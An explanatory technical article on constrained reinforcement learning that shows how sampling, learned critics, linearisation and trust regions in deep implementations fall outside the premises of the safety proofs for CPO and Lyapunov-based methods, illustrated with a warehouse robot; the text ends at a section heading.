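# How approximation in deep networks undoes the safety proofs of constrained reinforcement learning

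## What a safety guarantee in constrained reinforcement learning says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which counts harmful events such as collisions, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping cost under a limit. The field exists because trial and error can do damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could break itself or hurt people nearby while learning to assemble a new product.

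Several methods come with proofs of safety. Constrained policy optimization limits the size of each training update, Lyapunov methods check an inequality at every state, safety critics predict failures, and primal-dual methods adjust a penalty on cost. All of these proofs assume exact knowledge of some quantity that neural-network implementations only estimate. How useful the proofs are for those implementations depends on what they guarantee and how many of their assumptions the implementations meet.

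### A robot with a bump allowance

For example, a small wheeled robot might deliver parcels in a cluttered warehouse. At each time step it is in some state (its position, speed and sensor readings) and picks an action (steer, speed up, brake). The world then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, a number that is higher when it makes more progress towards its destination. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is the return. A policy, usually written π, is the rule that picks the actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Every training update changes the network's weights, producing a new policy. These successive policies are the iterates, and the engineers keep the last one.

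Most methods also need to forecast what follows from a state or an action. *Part 1*, the opening page of OpenAI's introductory course, defines the value V(s) as the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, even if the policy would not have chosen it, and then follows the policy. The difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. Costs have values and advantages too. If the robot is close to a shelf and can expect 3 more bumps under its present policy, but 5 if it first drives straight on, then driving straight on has a cost advantage of 2. A second neural network, called a critic, learns to predict these numbers from experience.

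The standard mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a distribution of starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) that depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. For example, the robot might incur a cost of 1 for every time step in which it touches an obstacle, with a cost limit d of 25. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. A policy is feasible if its true expected cost is at most d.

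Achiam and colleagues define the total as a discounted sum, in which an event at step t has weight γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite, but with γ = 0.99 a bump at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Benchmarks mostly use undiscounted totals, a difference that is easy to forget when comparing a proved bound with a measured cost.

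### Where exact solutions exist

For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities, the problem has an exact solution by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The trick is to stop looking at the policy and look at how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Let ρ(s,a) be the expected number of times (discounted, if costs are) that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, derive the key fact from the linearity of expectation: the expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s,a)·c(s,a) over all states and actions. Cost is a complicated function of the policy, but a linear one of the visits. So is reward. The whole problem becomes:

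- maximise the sum of ρ(s,a)·r(s,a)
- subject to the sum of ρ(s,a)·c(s,a) being at most d
- with every ρ(s,a) at least zero
- and, for every state s′, total visits to s′ equal to the probability of starting there plus γ times the sum of ρ(s,a)·P(s′|s,a).

The last line ensures that the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Once a solver has found the best ρ, *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) computes the policy π(a|s) by dividing ρ(s,a) by the total visits to s. States with no visits do not matter, since the agent never reaches them.

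A tiny version fits in a few lines. Say the robot has two routes, and ignore discounting. The short one through the clutter earns 10 and costs 40 bumps, and the long way round earns 4 and costs none. If x is the share of episodes in which it takes the short route, the expected cost is 40x and the expected return is 4 + 6x. The limit of 25 gives x = 0.625 and a return of 7.75. A robot that always took the same route would either break the limit or earn only 4. This is why, as Efroni and colleagues stress, the best policy of a CMDP may have to randomise, which an ordinary Markov decision process never requires. It need not randomise much. A linear program with one extra constraint has an optimal solution with at most one extra non-zero entry, so a single cost limit calls for a coin toss in at most one state. (Eitan Altman's textbook on CMDPs, which Routledge publishes, has sections on exactly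 this count.)

In this setting, all the quantities are exact and the solution is provably feasible. Yet in five episodes out of eight, the robot takes the short route and hits things 40 times in each, well over the allowance of 25. The solution is still feasible because the limit applies to the average across episodes.

### Four different promises

An average-cost guarantee, then, limits only the mean cost over many episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is under a limit of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. If bad episodes are rarer, they can cost even more without breaking the limit. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the general case, in which 95% of episodes cost nothing and the rest cost L, so the policy meets the limit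 as long as 0.05·L does not exceed it. For the robot, L can be as high as 500, which means spending half of a 1,000-step episode in contact with obstacles.

Real training produces policies that meet a limit on average but far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard methods on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, running 100 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps for each trained policy. On one task, constrained policy optimization met the limit with a mean cost of 19 over three training runs, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It also earned a return of only 2.9, while three of the other methods earned about 25 but broke the cost limit even on average. The figure of 139 is rough because it comes from ten episodes in each of three runs, but the gap between it and the limit is much too large to be noise. This result doesn't contradict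 a theorem about the mean, but limiting the mean is the wrong constraint for someone who wants few terrible episodes.

What they may want is a low probability of failure per episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a limit on the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. For the robot, suppose the unsafe state is the bottom of the loading-dock stairs. An average constraint can enforce a limit on this probability, because an episode with a failure contains at least one unsafe step, and so

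P(any unsafe step) ≤ expected number of unsafe steps.

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps under 0.01 is enough to keep the chance of a fall under 1%. With a limit of 25 instead, the bound is vacuous, because the inequality only bounds a probability by 25, which is true of every policy. A policy can also exceed the 0.01 limit and still keep the chance of a fall under 1%. For example, a robot that falls in 0.5% of episodes and then lies at the bottom for ten steps has an expected count of 0.05, although its chance of falling is half the acceptable level.

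*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument to discounted costs. Without discounting, a suitable choice of cost enforces the probability limit exactly. With discounting, the true failure probability can exceed the limit by an amount proportional to 1 − γ, unless the designer tightens the constraint to compensate. Satisfying the cumulative constraint is still sufficient, but not necessary, for meeting the probability limit. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that constraining the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

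A stricter guarantee allows no violation at any state. In Wachi and colleagues' formal version, the cost at each time step must stay under its threshold with probability 1. The robot may not touch anything, however long it has gone without contact. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that driving and robot manipulation need constraints of this kind. However, work labelled "state-wise" does not always aim for this guarantee. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) describes state-wise constraints as full compliance at each time step but aims for compliance in expectation, which is weaker.

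All of these concern what the policy does. Guarantees also differ in which policies they cover, and the weakest promises feasibility only at convergence. Many methods attach a weight to cost, the Lagrange multiplier, and raise it while cost is over the limit and lower it while cost is under. Achiam and colleagues point out that such an update gives a guarantee only for the policy at convergence, not for the intermediate policies. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) likewise objects that the resulting policy is safe only asymptotically. That may be good enough if the robot learns in a simulator, because its early collisions hurt nobody. If it learns on the warehouse floor, every intermediate policy drives it among real shelves and people, and the guarantee covers none of those policies. Even in the simulator, someone has to stop training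 at some finite point, and the guarantee does not cover the policy they keep, because that policy is not the limit of the sequence.

What a safety guarantee covers and when it applies can vary independently. The theorem behind constrained policy optimization bounds the average cost of every policy produced during training, but does little to limit the cost of a single bad episode.

### What deep learning puts in place of the exact quantities

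The linear program has one unknown for each pair of state and action. The state of the simulated humanoid in Achiam and colleagues' experiments consists of 102 numbers. Rounding each to ten levels would give 10^102 states, and the transition probabilities between them would still be unknown. According to Chow and colleagues, a main reason CMDPs had not caught on in reinforcement learning is that it is unclear how to extend linear programming to unknown models or to large and continuous spaces.

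Deep methods therefore use neural networks and samples instead of solving the problem exactly. Their proofs, however, still assume that some cost, gradient, critic or optimum is free of error. Five substitutions of approximate quantities for exact ones account for most of the difference between what the proofs assume and what the programs compute.

| The proof assumes | The program uses | For the robot |
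| --- | --- | --- |
| the true expected cost | the average cost of sampled episodes | bumps counted over the last 20 runs |
| the true constraint on the new policy | its linearisation around the old policy | a straight-line forecast of how bumps change with the network's weights |
| the true value function | a learned critic | a network's estimate of future bumps |
| a hard constraint | a penalty in the objective | points off for each bump |
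| full optimisation at every update | early stopping | some gradient steps, then on to fresh data |

Even the top row, which looks the most harmless, can cause frequent errors. Suppose the robot's current policy has no bumps in nine episodes out of ten and 300 in the tenth. Its true mean is 30, so it is not feasible. The program samples 20 episodes and compares their average with the limit of 25. The average is 0 if the sample contains no bad episodes and 15 if it contains one, so the policy passes in both cases. The chance of drawing at most one bad episode is about 39%. The check would be infallible with the true cost, but with sampled costs it passes this policy that often even when the mathematics and code are correct.

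The theorem behind the check that the robot passed has the form "if this number is the true expected cost and it is at most 25, the policy is feasible". The number was not the true expected cost, so the theorem does not apply and gives no reason to expect that the policy is feasible, or that it is not. The theorem is still true. A single case in which all its premises held and its conclusion did not would make it false, and a different theorem would then be needed, but the robot is not such a case.

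The safety theorems for these methods are true, but the deep-network implementations do not meet their premises. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, constrained policy optimization, "computes an approximation to the theoretically-justified update". In their survey, Wachi and colleagues mark which methods guarantee safety during training and which guarantee it after convergence, and they give constrained policy optimization neither mark.

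A system can also miss a premise by a little or a lot, which makes these cases harder to judge than a plain error in a proof. If a critic is off by 1%, the conclusion may still nearly hold, or the error may build up over a thousand steps until it doesn't. We can't tell which from a theorem with no error term, so we have to measure the error in trained systems or prove a new theorem that includes the error in its conclusion.

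## The proof behind constrained policy optimization and what the algorithm replaces

The error term in the theorem behind constrained policy optimization (CPO) covers only one of the method's approximations. Achiam and colleagues bound the error from evaluating a new policy on data from the old one, but not the errors from sampled costs, learned critics and linearization. The proof is short, and its steps show which quantities must be exact.

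### Forecasting the cost of a policy nobody has run

Each training update chooses a new policy π′ before it has been run, so the program has to predict π′'s constraint cost using only episodes from the old policy π.

An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 gives the exact answer. Let the robot follow π′, and score each step with the old policy's cost values: the cost at that step, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. On average this score equals the cost advantage A_C(s,a) of the action. Now add up the scores over an episode, with weight γ^t at step t. The value of every state after the first enters the sum twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is the episode's total cost minus the value of the starting state, which on average is J_C(π′) − J_C(π). So

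J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = Σ_s ρ_π′(s) · Σ_a π′(a|s) A_C(s,a)

where ρ_π′(s) is the expected number of discounted visits to state s under the new policy, and the advantages are those of the old one.

The new policy hasn't been run yet, so its visits, ρ_π′, are unknown. CPO uses the old policy's visits, ρ_π, instead. This gives the surrogate change in cost, L(π′), which matches the true change to first order, meaning that the error shrinks faster than the change in the network's weights as that change approaches zero.

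For larger changes, the surrogate can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot's old policy turns into a narrow aisle in 1% of episodes, and the turn itself adds no cost. The new policy turns into the aisle in half of all episodes and drives faster there, which has a cost advantage of 20 bumps. The surrogate weights that advantage by how often the old policy enters the aisle, which gives 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 extra bumps per episode. The true increase is 0.5 × 20 = 10.

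### An update that keeps every policy feasible

The forecast is wrong only to the extent that the two policies visit different states, so the next step of the proof limits that difference. At a given state, the total variation distance between π and π′ is half the sum of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| over all actions, which is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. If 1% moves at every state, the robot has about a 1% chance at each step of taking a different action than it would have under π, and the states it visits afterward may then differ too. With discounting, the steps at which this can happen have a total weight of 1/(1−γ), and the steps that follow a changed action have a weight of up to γ/(1−γ). Achiam and colleagues prove that the difference in visits, summed over all states, is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance.

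The forecast error is this difference in visits multiplied by the advantages at the states concerned. Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy at any state, ignoring its sign:

ε = max over s of |Σ_a π′(a|s) A_C(s,a)|

The error cannot exceed the total difference in visits times ε. That gives the paper's Corollary 2:

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + L(π′) + 2γε/(1−γ)² · (average total variation distance)

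The average is over the states that the old policy visits, so data from that policy is enough to estimate it. Earlier bounds used the largest distance at any state, which is impossible to determine from a finite set of episodes in a large problem.

Training code usually limits KL divergence instead of total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, the error term is at most β√D, where D is the average KL divergence between the policies and β = √2·γε/(1−γ)².

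An update can now include its own worst-case error in the constraint. From the current policy π_k, choose the policy π′ that does the following:

- maximise the surrogate change in reward, minus a penalty α√D
- subject to J_C(π_k) + L(π′) + β√D ≤ d.

Suppose π_k is feasible. Then the problem has a solution, because keeping π_k makes both L and D zero and leaves J_C(π_k) ≤ d. The true cost of the policy the update produces is no higher than the left side of the constraint, so that policy is feasible too. If the first policy is feasible, every later one is. The reward penalty likewise ensures that return never falls.

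Any policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, however the program found it, so the update doesn't have to find the best solution to be safe. But this guarantee holds only if the inequality uses the current policy's true cost, its true advantages, the true average over the states it visits, and a β large enough for the ε of whichever policy the update picks. That ε is a maximum over all states, including states the robot has never entered.

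### The trust region and the violation it permits

Achiam and colleagues never run this update. They expect it to take steps that are too small to be practical, because the penalty is steep when the discount factor is close to 1. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, had run into the same problem with reward alone. Their theory also called for a penalty on divergence, and they replaced it with a fixed cap on KL divergence, the trust region, so that the policy could take larger steps. CPO adopts the cap:

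- maximise the surrogate change in reward
- subject to J_C(π_k) + L(π′) ≤ d
- and D ≤ δ.

The term β√D has disappeared from the cost constraint. This loosens the guarantee without removing it, since the cap still limits how large the missing term can be. Proposition 2 of the paper puts the limit at

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)²

So even with exact quantities, CPO may produce an infeasible policy. The violation doesn't accumulate across updates, because each update's constraint starts from the current policy's own cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, which is accurate for the exact trust-region problem.

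The new theorem also justifies one substitution that Schulman and colleagues had called a heuristic. Their proof needed a cap on KL divergence at every state, but in practice they capped the average. Corollary 2 works with the average.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* gives no figure for the permitted violation, but its experimental settings, a discount factor γ of 0.995 and a KL step δ of 0.01, are enough to calculate one. The bound lets the cost exceed its limit by √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)², or about 5,629ε. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ) = 200. With the limit of 10 used in two of the paper's tasks, the bound reaches 200 when ε is 190/5,629, or about 0.034, and is vacuous for any larger ε.

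An ε of 0.034 is easy to exceed. For the robot near the shelf, driving straight on has a cost advantage of 2. If the current policy drives straight on or steers away with equal probability, steering away must have an advantage of −2, because advantages average zero under the policy's own choices. If the new policy drives straight on 51% of the time, its expected advantage in that state is 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 2 = 0.04. This shift of one percentage point in one state is enough to make the bound vacuous for an update that uses its whole KL allowance. A KL step of 0.01 lets action probabilities shift by up to 7 percentage points on average.

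The margin is even smaller in the paper's Point-Gather task, where a simulated point robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. Each of the eight bombs has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.1. The bound exceeds the worst possible cost once ε passes 0.0014.

The same formula gives the largest step that the exact update would allow. This too is a calculation from the formula, not a result in the paper. Suppose the current policy's cost is one unit under the limit, the surrogate predicts no change in cost, and ε is 0.1. Then β = √2 × 0.995 × 0.1 × 40,000 ≈ 5,630, and β√D ≤ 1 requires D to be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. CPO uses a step about 300,000 times larger.

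That comparison somewhat understates the step the theory allows, because it holds ε fixed while the policy hardly moves. In fact, ε shrinks with the step, since a policy that barely differs from the old one has an expected advantage near zero in every state. The older bound of Schulman and colleagues accounts for this. Applied to cost, and assuming that no single action has an advantage above 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. That limit is still about 160 times smaller than 0.01, and it applies at the worst state instead of on average. Under either bound, training with provably safe steps would be too slow to be practical.

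### From the trust-region problem to a program

Proposition 2 covers any policy that satisfies the two inequalities of the trust-region problem. For a neural network, however, solving that problem directly is too expensive, so CPO solves a simpler one. Let x be the change in the network's weights, g the gradient of the reward surrogate, b the gradient of the cost surrogate, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it is under). The program chooses x to

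- maximise gᵀx
- subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0
- and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The top two lines are linearisations, which treat reward and cost as straight lines through the current policy. Linearising the reward can hurt only reward. Linearising the cost removes the safety bound if nothing else corrects it, because a policy can satisfy c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and still break the inequality that Proposition 2 assumes. If the robot's cost is 9 and the linear estimate after the update is 10, upward curvature may take the surrogate to 11. The curvature matters less for small steps, but calculating how small they must be requires knowing how sharply the cost surrogate can bend, and nobody knows that for a neural network.

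The last line replaces the KL divergence with its second-order expansion. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so the leading term is quadratic, and the matrix H holds its coefficients. This substitution loosens the bound, but the rest of the argument still holds. For example, if the true divergence is twice δ, the excess in Proposition 2 grows by a factor of √2.

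The solution involves H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, and H has one row and one column for every weight. The humanoid's policy network in the paper has about 9,000 weights, so H has about 80 million entries. CPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution of Hx = g in repeated steps and only multiplies H by vectors. Stopping early leaves an error. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) lists the default settings of a current benchmark library, which stops this method after 15 iterations for CPO and adds 0.1 to the diagonal of H for numerical stability. The resulting x solves a slightly different problem and may break the linearised cost constraint, so this approximation also removes the bound if the error goes undetected.

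CPO catches some of the approximation error with a backtracking line search. Before accepting an update, it tries the full step, checks the constraints, and shortens the step if any are violated. In the settings that Wagner and colleagues list, each try is a fifth shorter than the last, up to 15 times. The check uses the surrogate itself. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, for the unconstrained method, that the search evaluates the surrogate and the KL divergence on the collected data without the Taylor approximations. A step that looked safe only because of the linear or quadratic approximation, or an unfinished conjugate gradient run, will therefore fail the check.

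With exact expectations, this check would restore Proposition 2 in full, however crude the search for a candidate, because any accepted candidate would satisfy both inequalities. The line search cannot correct sampling error, because it checks each candidate against the same data used to propose it.

The algorithm estimates g, b, H, the current cost J_C(π_k) and the advantages, all from one batch of episodes. The humanoid's batches hold 50,000 steps in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a batch can contain as few as 50 episodes. If the batch underestimates the policy's cost by 3, both the proposal and the line search use a limit that is effectively 3 too high. Selection makes the problem worse, because the program looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, and so tends to favour policies whose cost the batch underestimates.

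The advantage estimates have another source of error because they depend partly on a learned critic. Achiam and colleagues blend the critic's predictions with the observed costs, using a parameter between 0 and 1. At 1, the estimate relies on the observed costs and uses the critic only as a baseline, while lower values give the critic's predictions more weight. For the ant and humanoid robots, a value of 1 caused large overestimates of the cost gradient, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. That makes sense for a policy near or over its limit, because overestimating the gradient makes a short step back look sufficient. They tried three values and settled on 0.5, which worked, but the theorem has no term for the noise at high values or the critic's bias at low ones.

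Sampling therefore removes the bound. If we knew the size of the sampling error, we could add it to the right side of Proposition 2 and get a looser bound. But the proof doesn't give that size, and the algorithm computes neither a confidence interval for the cost nor an estimate of ε. Proposition 2 allows a violation even when every expectation is exact, so Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) overstate CPO's safety when they write in *Embedding Safety into RL* that it guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples.

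Wagner and colleagues provide some evidence on the relative size of these errors. They compared predicted with actual changes for their own method, which shares CPO's linearised surrogates and quadratic KL model. The linear forecast of cost was accurate, and the quadratic formula overestimated KL divergence, which made the trust region tighter than necessary. So the Taylor approximations may do little harm in practice. But the comparison used the same samples and surrogate for both the predicted and actual changes, so it doesn't measure how far either was from the new policy's true cost.

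### When the policy is already over the limit

Sooner or later an update produces an infeasible policy. If it is only slightly over the limit, the next update may still find a policy within the trust region that satisfies the cost constraint. If it is too far over, no such policy exists. CPO then gives up on reward for one update and moves in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest:

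x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

A line search follows, as before. Proposition 2 does not apply to this step, however good the estimates are, because it assumes that the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint, and here no new policy can. Corollary 2 still bounds the change in cost from the old policy to the new one, but the new cost may remain well above d, and the theory does not limit how many such steps the policy will need.

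Recovery steps can also permanently limit reward. Wagner and colleagues construct a small problem with a cost limit of zero. One action leads from the first state to a second, where one choice is harmful and the other is safe. The best policy always enters the second state and makes the safe choice there. An initial policy that sometimes makes the harmful choice is infeasible, so CPO concentrates on reducing cost. Because entering the second state exposes the agent to the harmful choice, CPO never increases the chance of entering it, and the reward stays permanently below the optimum. The example uses exact quantities, so better estimates would not help.

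### How much the authors claim

Achiam and colleagues are fairly open about this. Their abstract claims "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and "near" accurately describes what Proposition 2 proves. They also say that approximation and sampling errors call for extra caution. But in the related work section they drop the qualification and describe CPO as the first policy search algorithm for CMDPs that "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training" and works with neural networks. The theorem supports that claim only for the penalised update, which nobody ran.

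"Constrained Policy Optimization" also gives a good argument for the trust region itself. A worst-case bound can be enormous even when typical errors are small, and the surrogate matches the true change in cost to first order. The practical version of Schulman and colleagues' method departed from the theory in the same way, yet it had usually improved reward from one update to the next. It was reasonable to expect similar behaviour for cost, but that expectation rests on experience with the method, and the proof adds little support at a KL step of 0.01.

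"Constrained Policy Optimization" uses cost shaping as a practical safeguard. The algorithm constrains a larger cost, C⁺ = C + Δ, where a second neural network estimates Δ as the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the task). If Δ averages 0.01 per step, its discounted total is 2, so a policy that keeps the discounted total of C⁺ under 10 must keep that of the true cost C under 8. The shaped cost also gives the optimization an earlier signal, because Δ rises before the robot hits anything.

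In the paper's experiments, this margin made up for most of CPO's violations. It is still an engineering margin, and its size depends on a learned predictor. To restore the guarantee, the margin would have to match the excess in Proposition 2. With a limit of 10, that excess is larger than the whole limit once ε passes 0.0018. Subtracting such a margin would make the limit negative, and no policy can meet a negative limit on collisions.

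### Variants that restore some of the premises

Later methods in the same family each fix part of this. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) handles infeasible policies, which already violate the constraints. Its update takes a trust-region step for reward alone, then projects the result onto the constraint set, moving to the closest policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint. For a feasible starting policy, Yang et al. prove the same bound as Proposition 2. They also prove a similar bound for an infeasible starting policy, for which CPO has no counterpart. In that bound, the KL step δ is increased by the divergence that the policy must cover, according to the linear model, to get back under the limit.

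The proofs assume that the constraint set is convex, which Yang and colleagues concede may be false for the real set, and that KL divergence is nearly symmetric, which holds only for small steps. The program still linearises and samples, but it omits CPO's line search. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage, although the line search was the part of CPO that could catch a bad linearisation. At a discount factor of 0.995, their smaller KL step of 10⁻⁴ cuts the excess from 5,629 times ε to about 563 times ε. In their two traffic tasks, where the discount factor is 0.999, the same step gives an excess of more than 14,000 times ε.

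*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) addresses the linearisation. Its method starts from a feasible policy, tests the constraint at sampled points around the current weights, and assumes limits on how quickly the constraint can change between them. If these limits are correct, they determine how far an update can safely go. In practice, the method initially sets them from the steepest slope among the samples, so they could be too low if an unsampled direction is steeper.

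The method of Wagner and colleagues removes the separate recovery phase. Each update must reduce cost by at least a fixed fraction of the largest reduction possible within the trust region, and may increase reward as far as that requirement allows. They prove that the exact version converges to the lowest possible cost in finite problems. For the gradient-based version, they prove that a short enough step lowers the true cost, but how short it must be depends on an unknown smoothness constant. They are concerned only with the final policy and assume that training happens where violations do no harm.

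Milosevic and colleagues come closest to restoring the original promise that every iterate is feasible. They add a barrier term to the trust region's distance measure, and this term grows without limit as a policy's cost approaches d. A trust region of any finite size then contains only feasible policies. If training started from a safe policy, the exact update would never violate the constraint and would not need CPO's steep penalty.

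The C-TRPO paper states that the exact update cannot be computed. The new distance depends on the expected cost of the current policy, which the program can only estimate, and on that of the proposed policy, which it does not have. C-TRPO instead uses the surrogate change in cost, as CPO does, so it allows the same kind of worst-case violation. Its bound on that violation is somewhat tighter than CPO's, because the barrier uses up part of the KL allowance whenever a step changes the cost. The paper also proves that a policy that starts in the safe set cannot leave it in the limit of infinitely small steps with exact gradients, if the policy class can represent every possible behaviour.

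C-TRPO needs a recovery step too. Once a policy leaves the safe set, the algorithm minimises cost until the estimated cost falls to 80% of the limit, then resumes maximising reward. This buffer keeps policies away from the boundary, where the barrier is most sensitive to errors. To test that sensitivity, Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated ant under a speed limit and added random noise to the cost value estimates. The more noise they added, the more the policies exceeded the limit during training.

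## Lyapunov methods: a condition at every state, checked at some

CPO's forecast of cost is inaccurate when the new policy visits states that the old one rarely entered. Lyapunov methods avoid forecasting visits by replacing the single limit on expected total cost with a condition at each state. A policy that meets the condition at every state stays within the original limit, whichever states it visits. In a problem with a few thousand states, a program can check them all. With neural networks, it checks only the states in a batch of data, and the proof doesn't cover a policy that meets the condition only at those states.

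### A budget for the cost still to come

Control engineers show that a system settles down by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that the system keeps losing. Chow and colleagues use a Lyapunov function L(s), unrelated to CPO's surrogate L(π′), as a budget for future cost. If L(s) = 8, the robot in state s is allowed at most 8 more bumps, on average, before the episode ends.

Start from a feasible policy π, and write c(s) for the cost of a step in state s. L is a Lyapunov function for π if

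- L is never negative, and is zero once the episode is over
- L(s₀) ≤ d, where s₀ is the starting state
- c(s) + E_π[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) at every state s before the end, where s′ is the next state.

The last line keeps the robot within its budget by requiring that the amount it uses now, plus the budget it expects to have at the next step, not exceed the budget it has now.

Now take any other policy π′ that satisfies the last line with the same L. Applying the inequality at the first state, then at the second, and so on gives

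L(s₀) ≥ E[c(s₀) + L(s₁)] ≥ E[c(s₀) + c(s₁) + L(s₂)] ≥ … ≥ J_C(π′)

When the episode ends, the remaining L term is zero, leaving only the costs. Since L(s₀) is at most d, J_C(π′) is also at most d, and π′ is feasible. Chow and colleagues assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, but discounting can replace that assumption.

This proof does not depend on the distance between the policies or on a trust region. The new policy can behave completely differently from the old one, as long as the inequality holds at the states it reaches. But it may reach states that the old policy never entered, and data from the old policy cannot confirm the inequality there.

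### Handing out the unused budget

Suppose the robot's current policy averages 15 bumps in episodes of 200 steps, and the limit is 25. The simplest Lyapunov function is the policy's own expected future cost, which satisfies the inequality with equality. With this choice, a new policy could not take more risk than the old one at any state, so the other 10 bumps allowed by the limit would go unused.

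Chow and colleagues therefore add an imaginary cost at each state, the auxiliary cost, written η(s) here. L(s) becomes the expected future total of c and η under the old policy. The old policy never actually pays η, so it satisfies the inequality with η(s) to spare, and the new policy may use that slack. The requirement L(s₀) ≤ d limits how much slack there is to distribute. If η is the same at every state, its largest permitted value is

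η = (d − J_C(π)) / (expected length of an episode)

For the robot this is 10/200, or 0.05 bumps per step. With discounting, η = (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π)).

In the discounted case, *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) shows that a constant η lets the method use ordinary cost values in place of L. The condition on π′ is then that its expected cost advantage is at most η at every state. The identity behind CPO leads to the same guarantee. It gives the change in cost as the sum of these advantages, weighted by the new policy's discounted visits to each state. The visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the cost rises by at most η/(1 − γ), which is the unused budget. CPO has to estimate how the visits are distributed, but here the distribution doesn't matter because the expected advantage is at most η at every state.

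Without discounting, the condition also has to account for episode length, because each extra step adds 0.05 bumps to the allowance and a robot could be allowed more bumps just by taking longer. The undiscounted condition prevents this by counting η against each action for every step it is expected to add to the episode.

The auxiliary cost η need not be constant. Chow and colleagues prove that some auxiliary cost turns L into the expected future cost of the best policy, but computing it requires knowing that policy. They also show that a computable L is sure to allow the best policy if the starting policy is already close enough to it. With the settings of their grid-world experiments (a limit of 5, at most 200 steps, a cost of 1 per step on an obstacle), their formula permits a total variation distance between the two policies of at most 0.006 percentage points at any state. Nobody will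 meet that condition in practice, which may reduce reward but does not compromise safety.

Their planning algorithm instead looks for the auxiliary cost with the largest sum over states, which puts the whole unused budget on the state that the current policy visits least. If the robot enters a storeroom once in 100 episodes, its 10 unused bumps become an allowance of 1,000 in the storeroom and zero everywhere else. This is still safe if the visit counts are exact, because L is so large in the storeroom that any extra visit uses up a huge amount of budget. But if the robot actually enters twice in 100 episodes rather than once, the bound on its cost rises from 25 to 35. The deep versions use a constant allowance, which is less sensitive to such errors.

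### What safe policy iteration guarantees

Each iteration of safe policy iteration, the exact algorithm, computes L for the current policy and then chooses, at each state, the action probabilities that maximize expected reward subject to the inequality. The expected reward and the inequality are both linear in these probabilities, so the choice at each state is a small linear program. On a 60-by-60 grid, solving all of these programs took Chow and colleagues about 25 seconds per iteration, and the algorithm needed 60 iterations.

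By their Proposition 1, if the current policy is feasible, the updated policy is also feasible and its expected reward is no lower from any state. Most of the proof has already been given. A feasible policy has a nonnegative leftover budget, so a suitable L exists. The current policy satisfies the inequality, so every linear program has a solution. The chain of inequalities then bounds the cost of any policy the programs return.

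The proposition assumes finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and a feasible starting policy. Chow and colleagues describe the last assumption as "without loss of generality", since one could start from the policy with the lowest cost. That is reasonable when the transition probabilities are known, because dynamic programming can find this policy before the robot moves. When they are unknown, the robot has to learn the policy by trial and error, and it collides with things while learning.

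In their deep-learning experiments, Chow and colleagues start from a randomised policy to make the tasks harder. If that policy is over the limit, the formula for η gives a negative allowance, and the new policy must improve on the old one by a fixed amount at every state. This is impossible at a state where every action has the same expected cost and duration.

### Networks, batches and distillation

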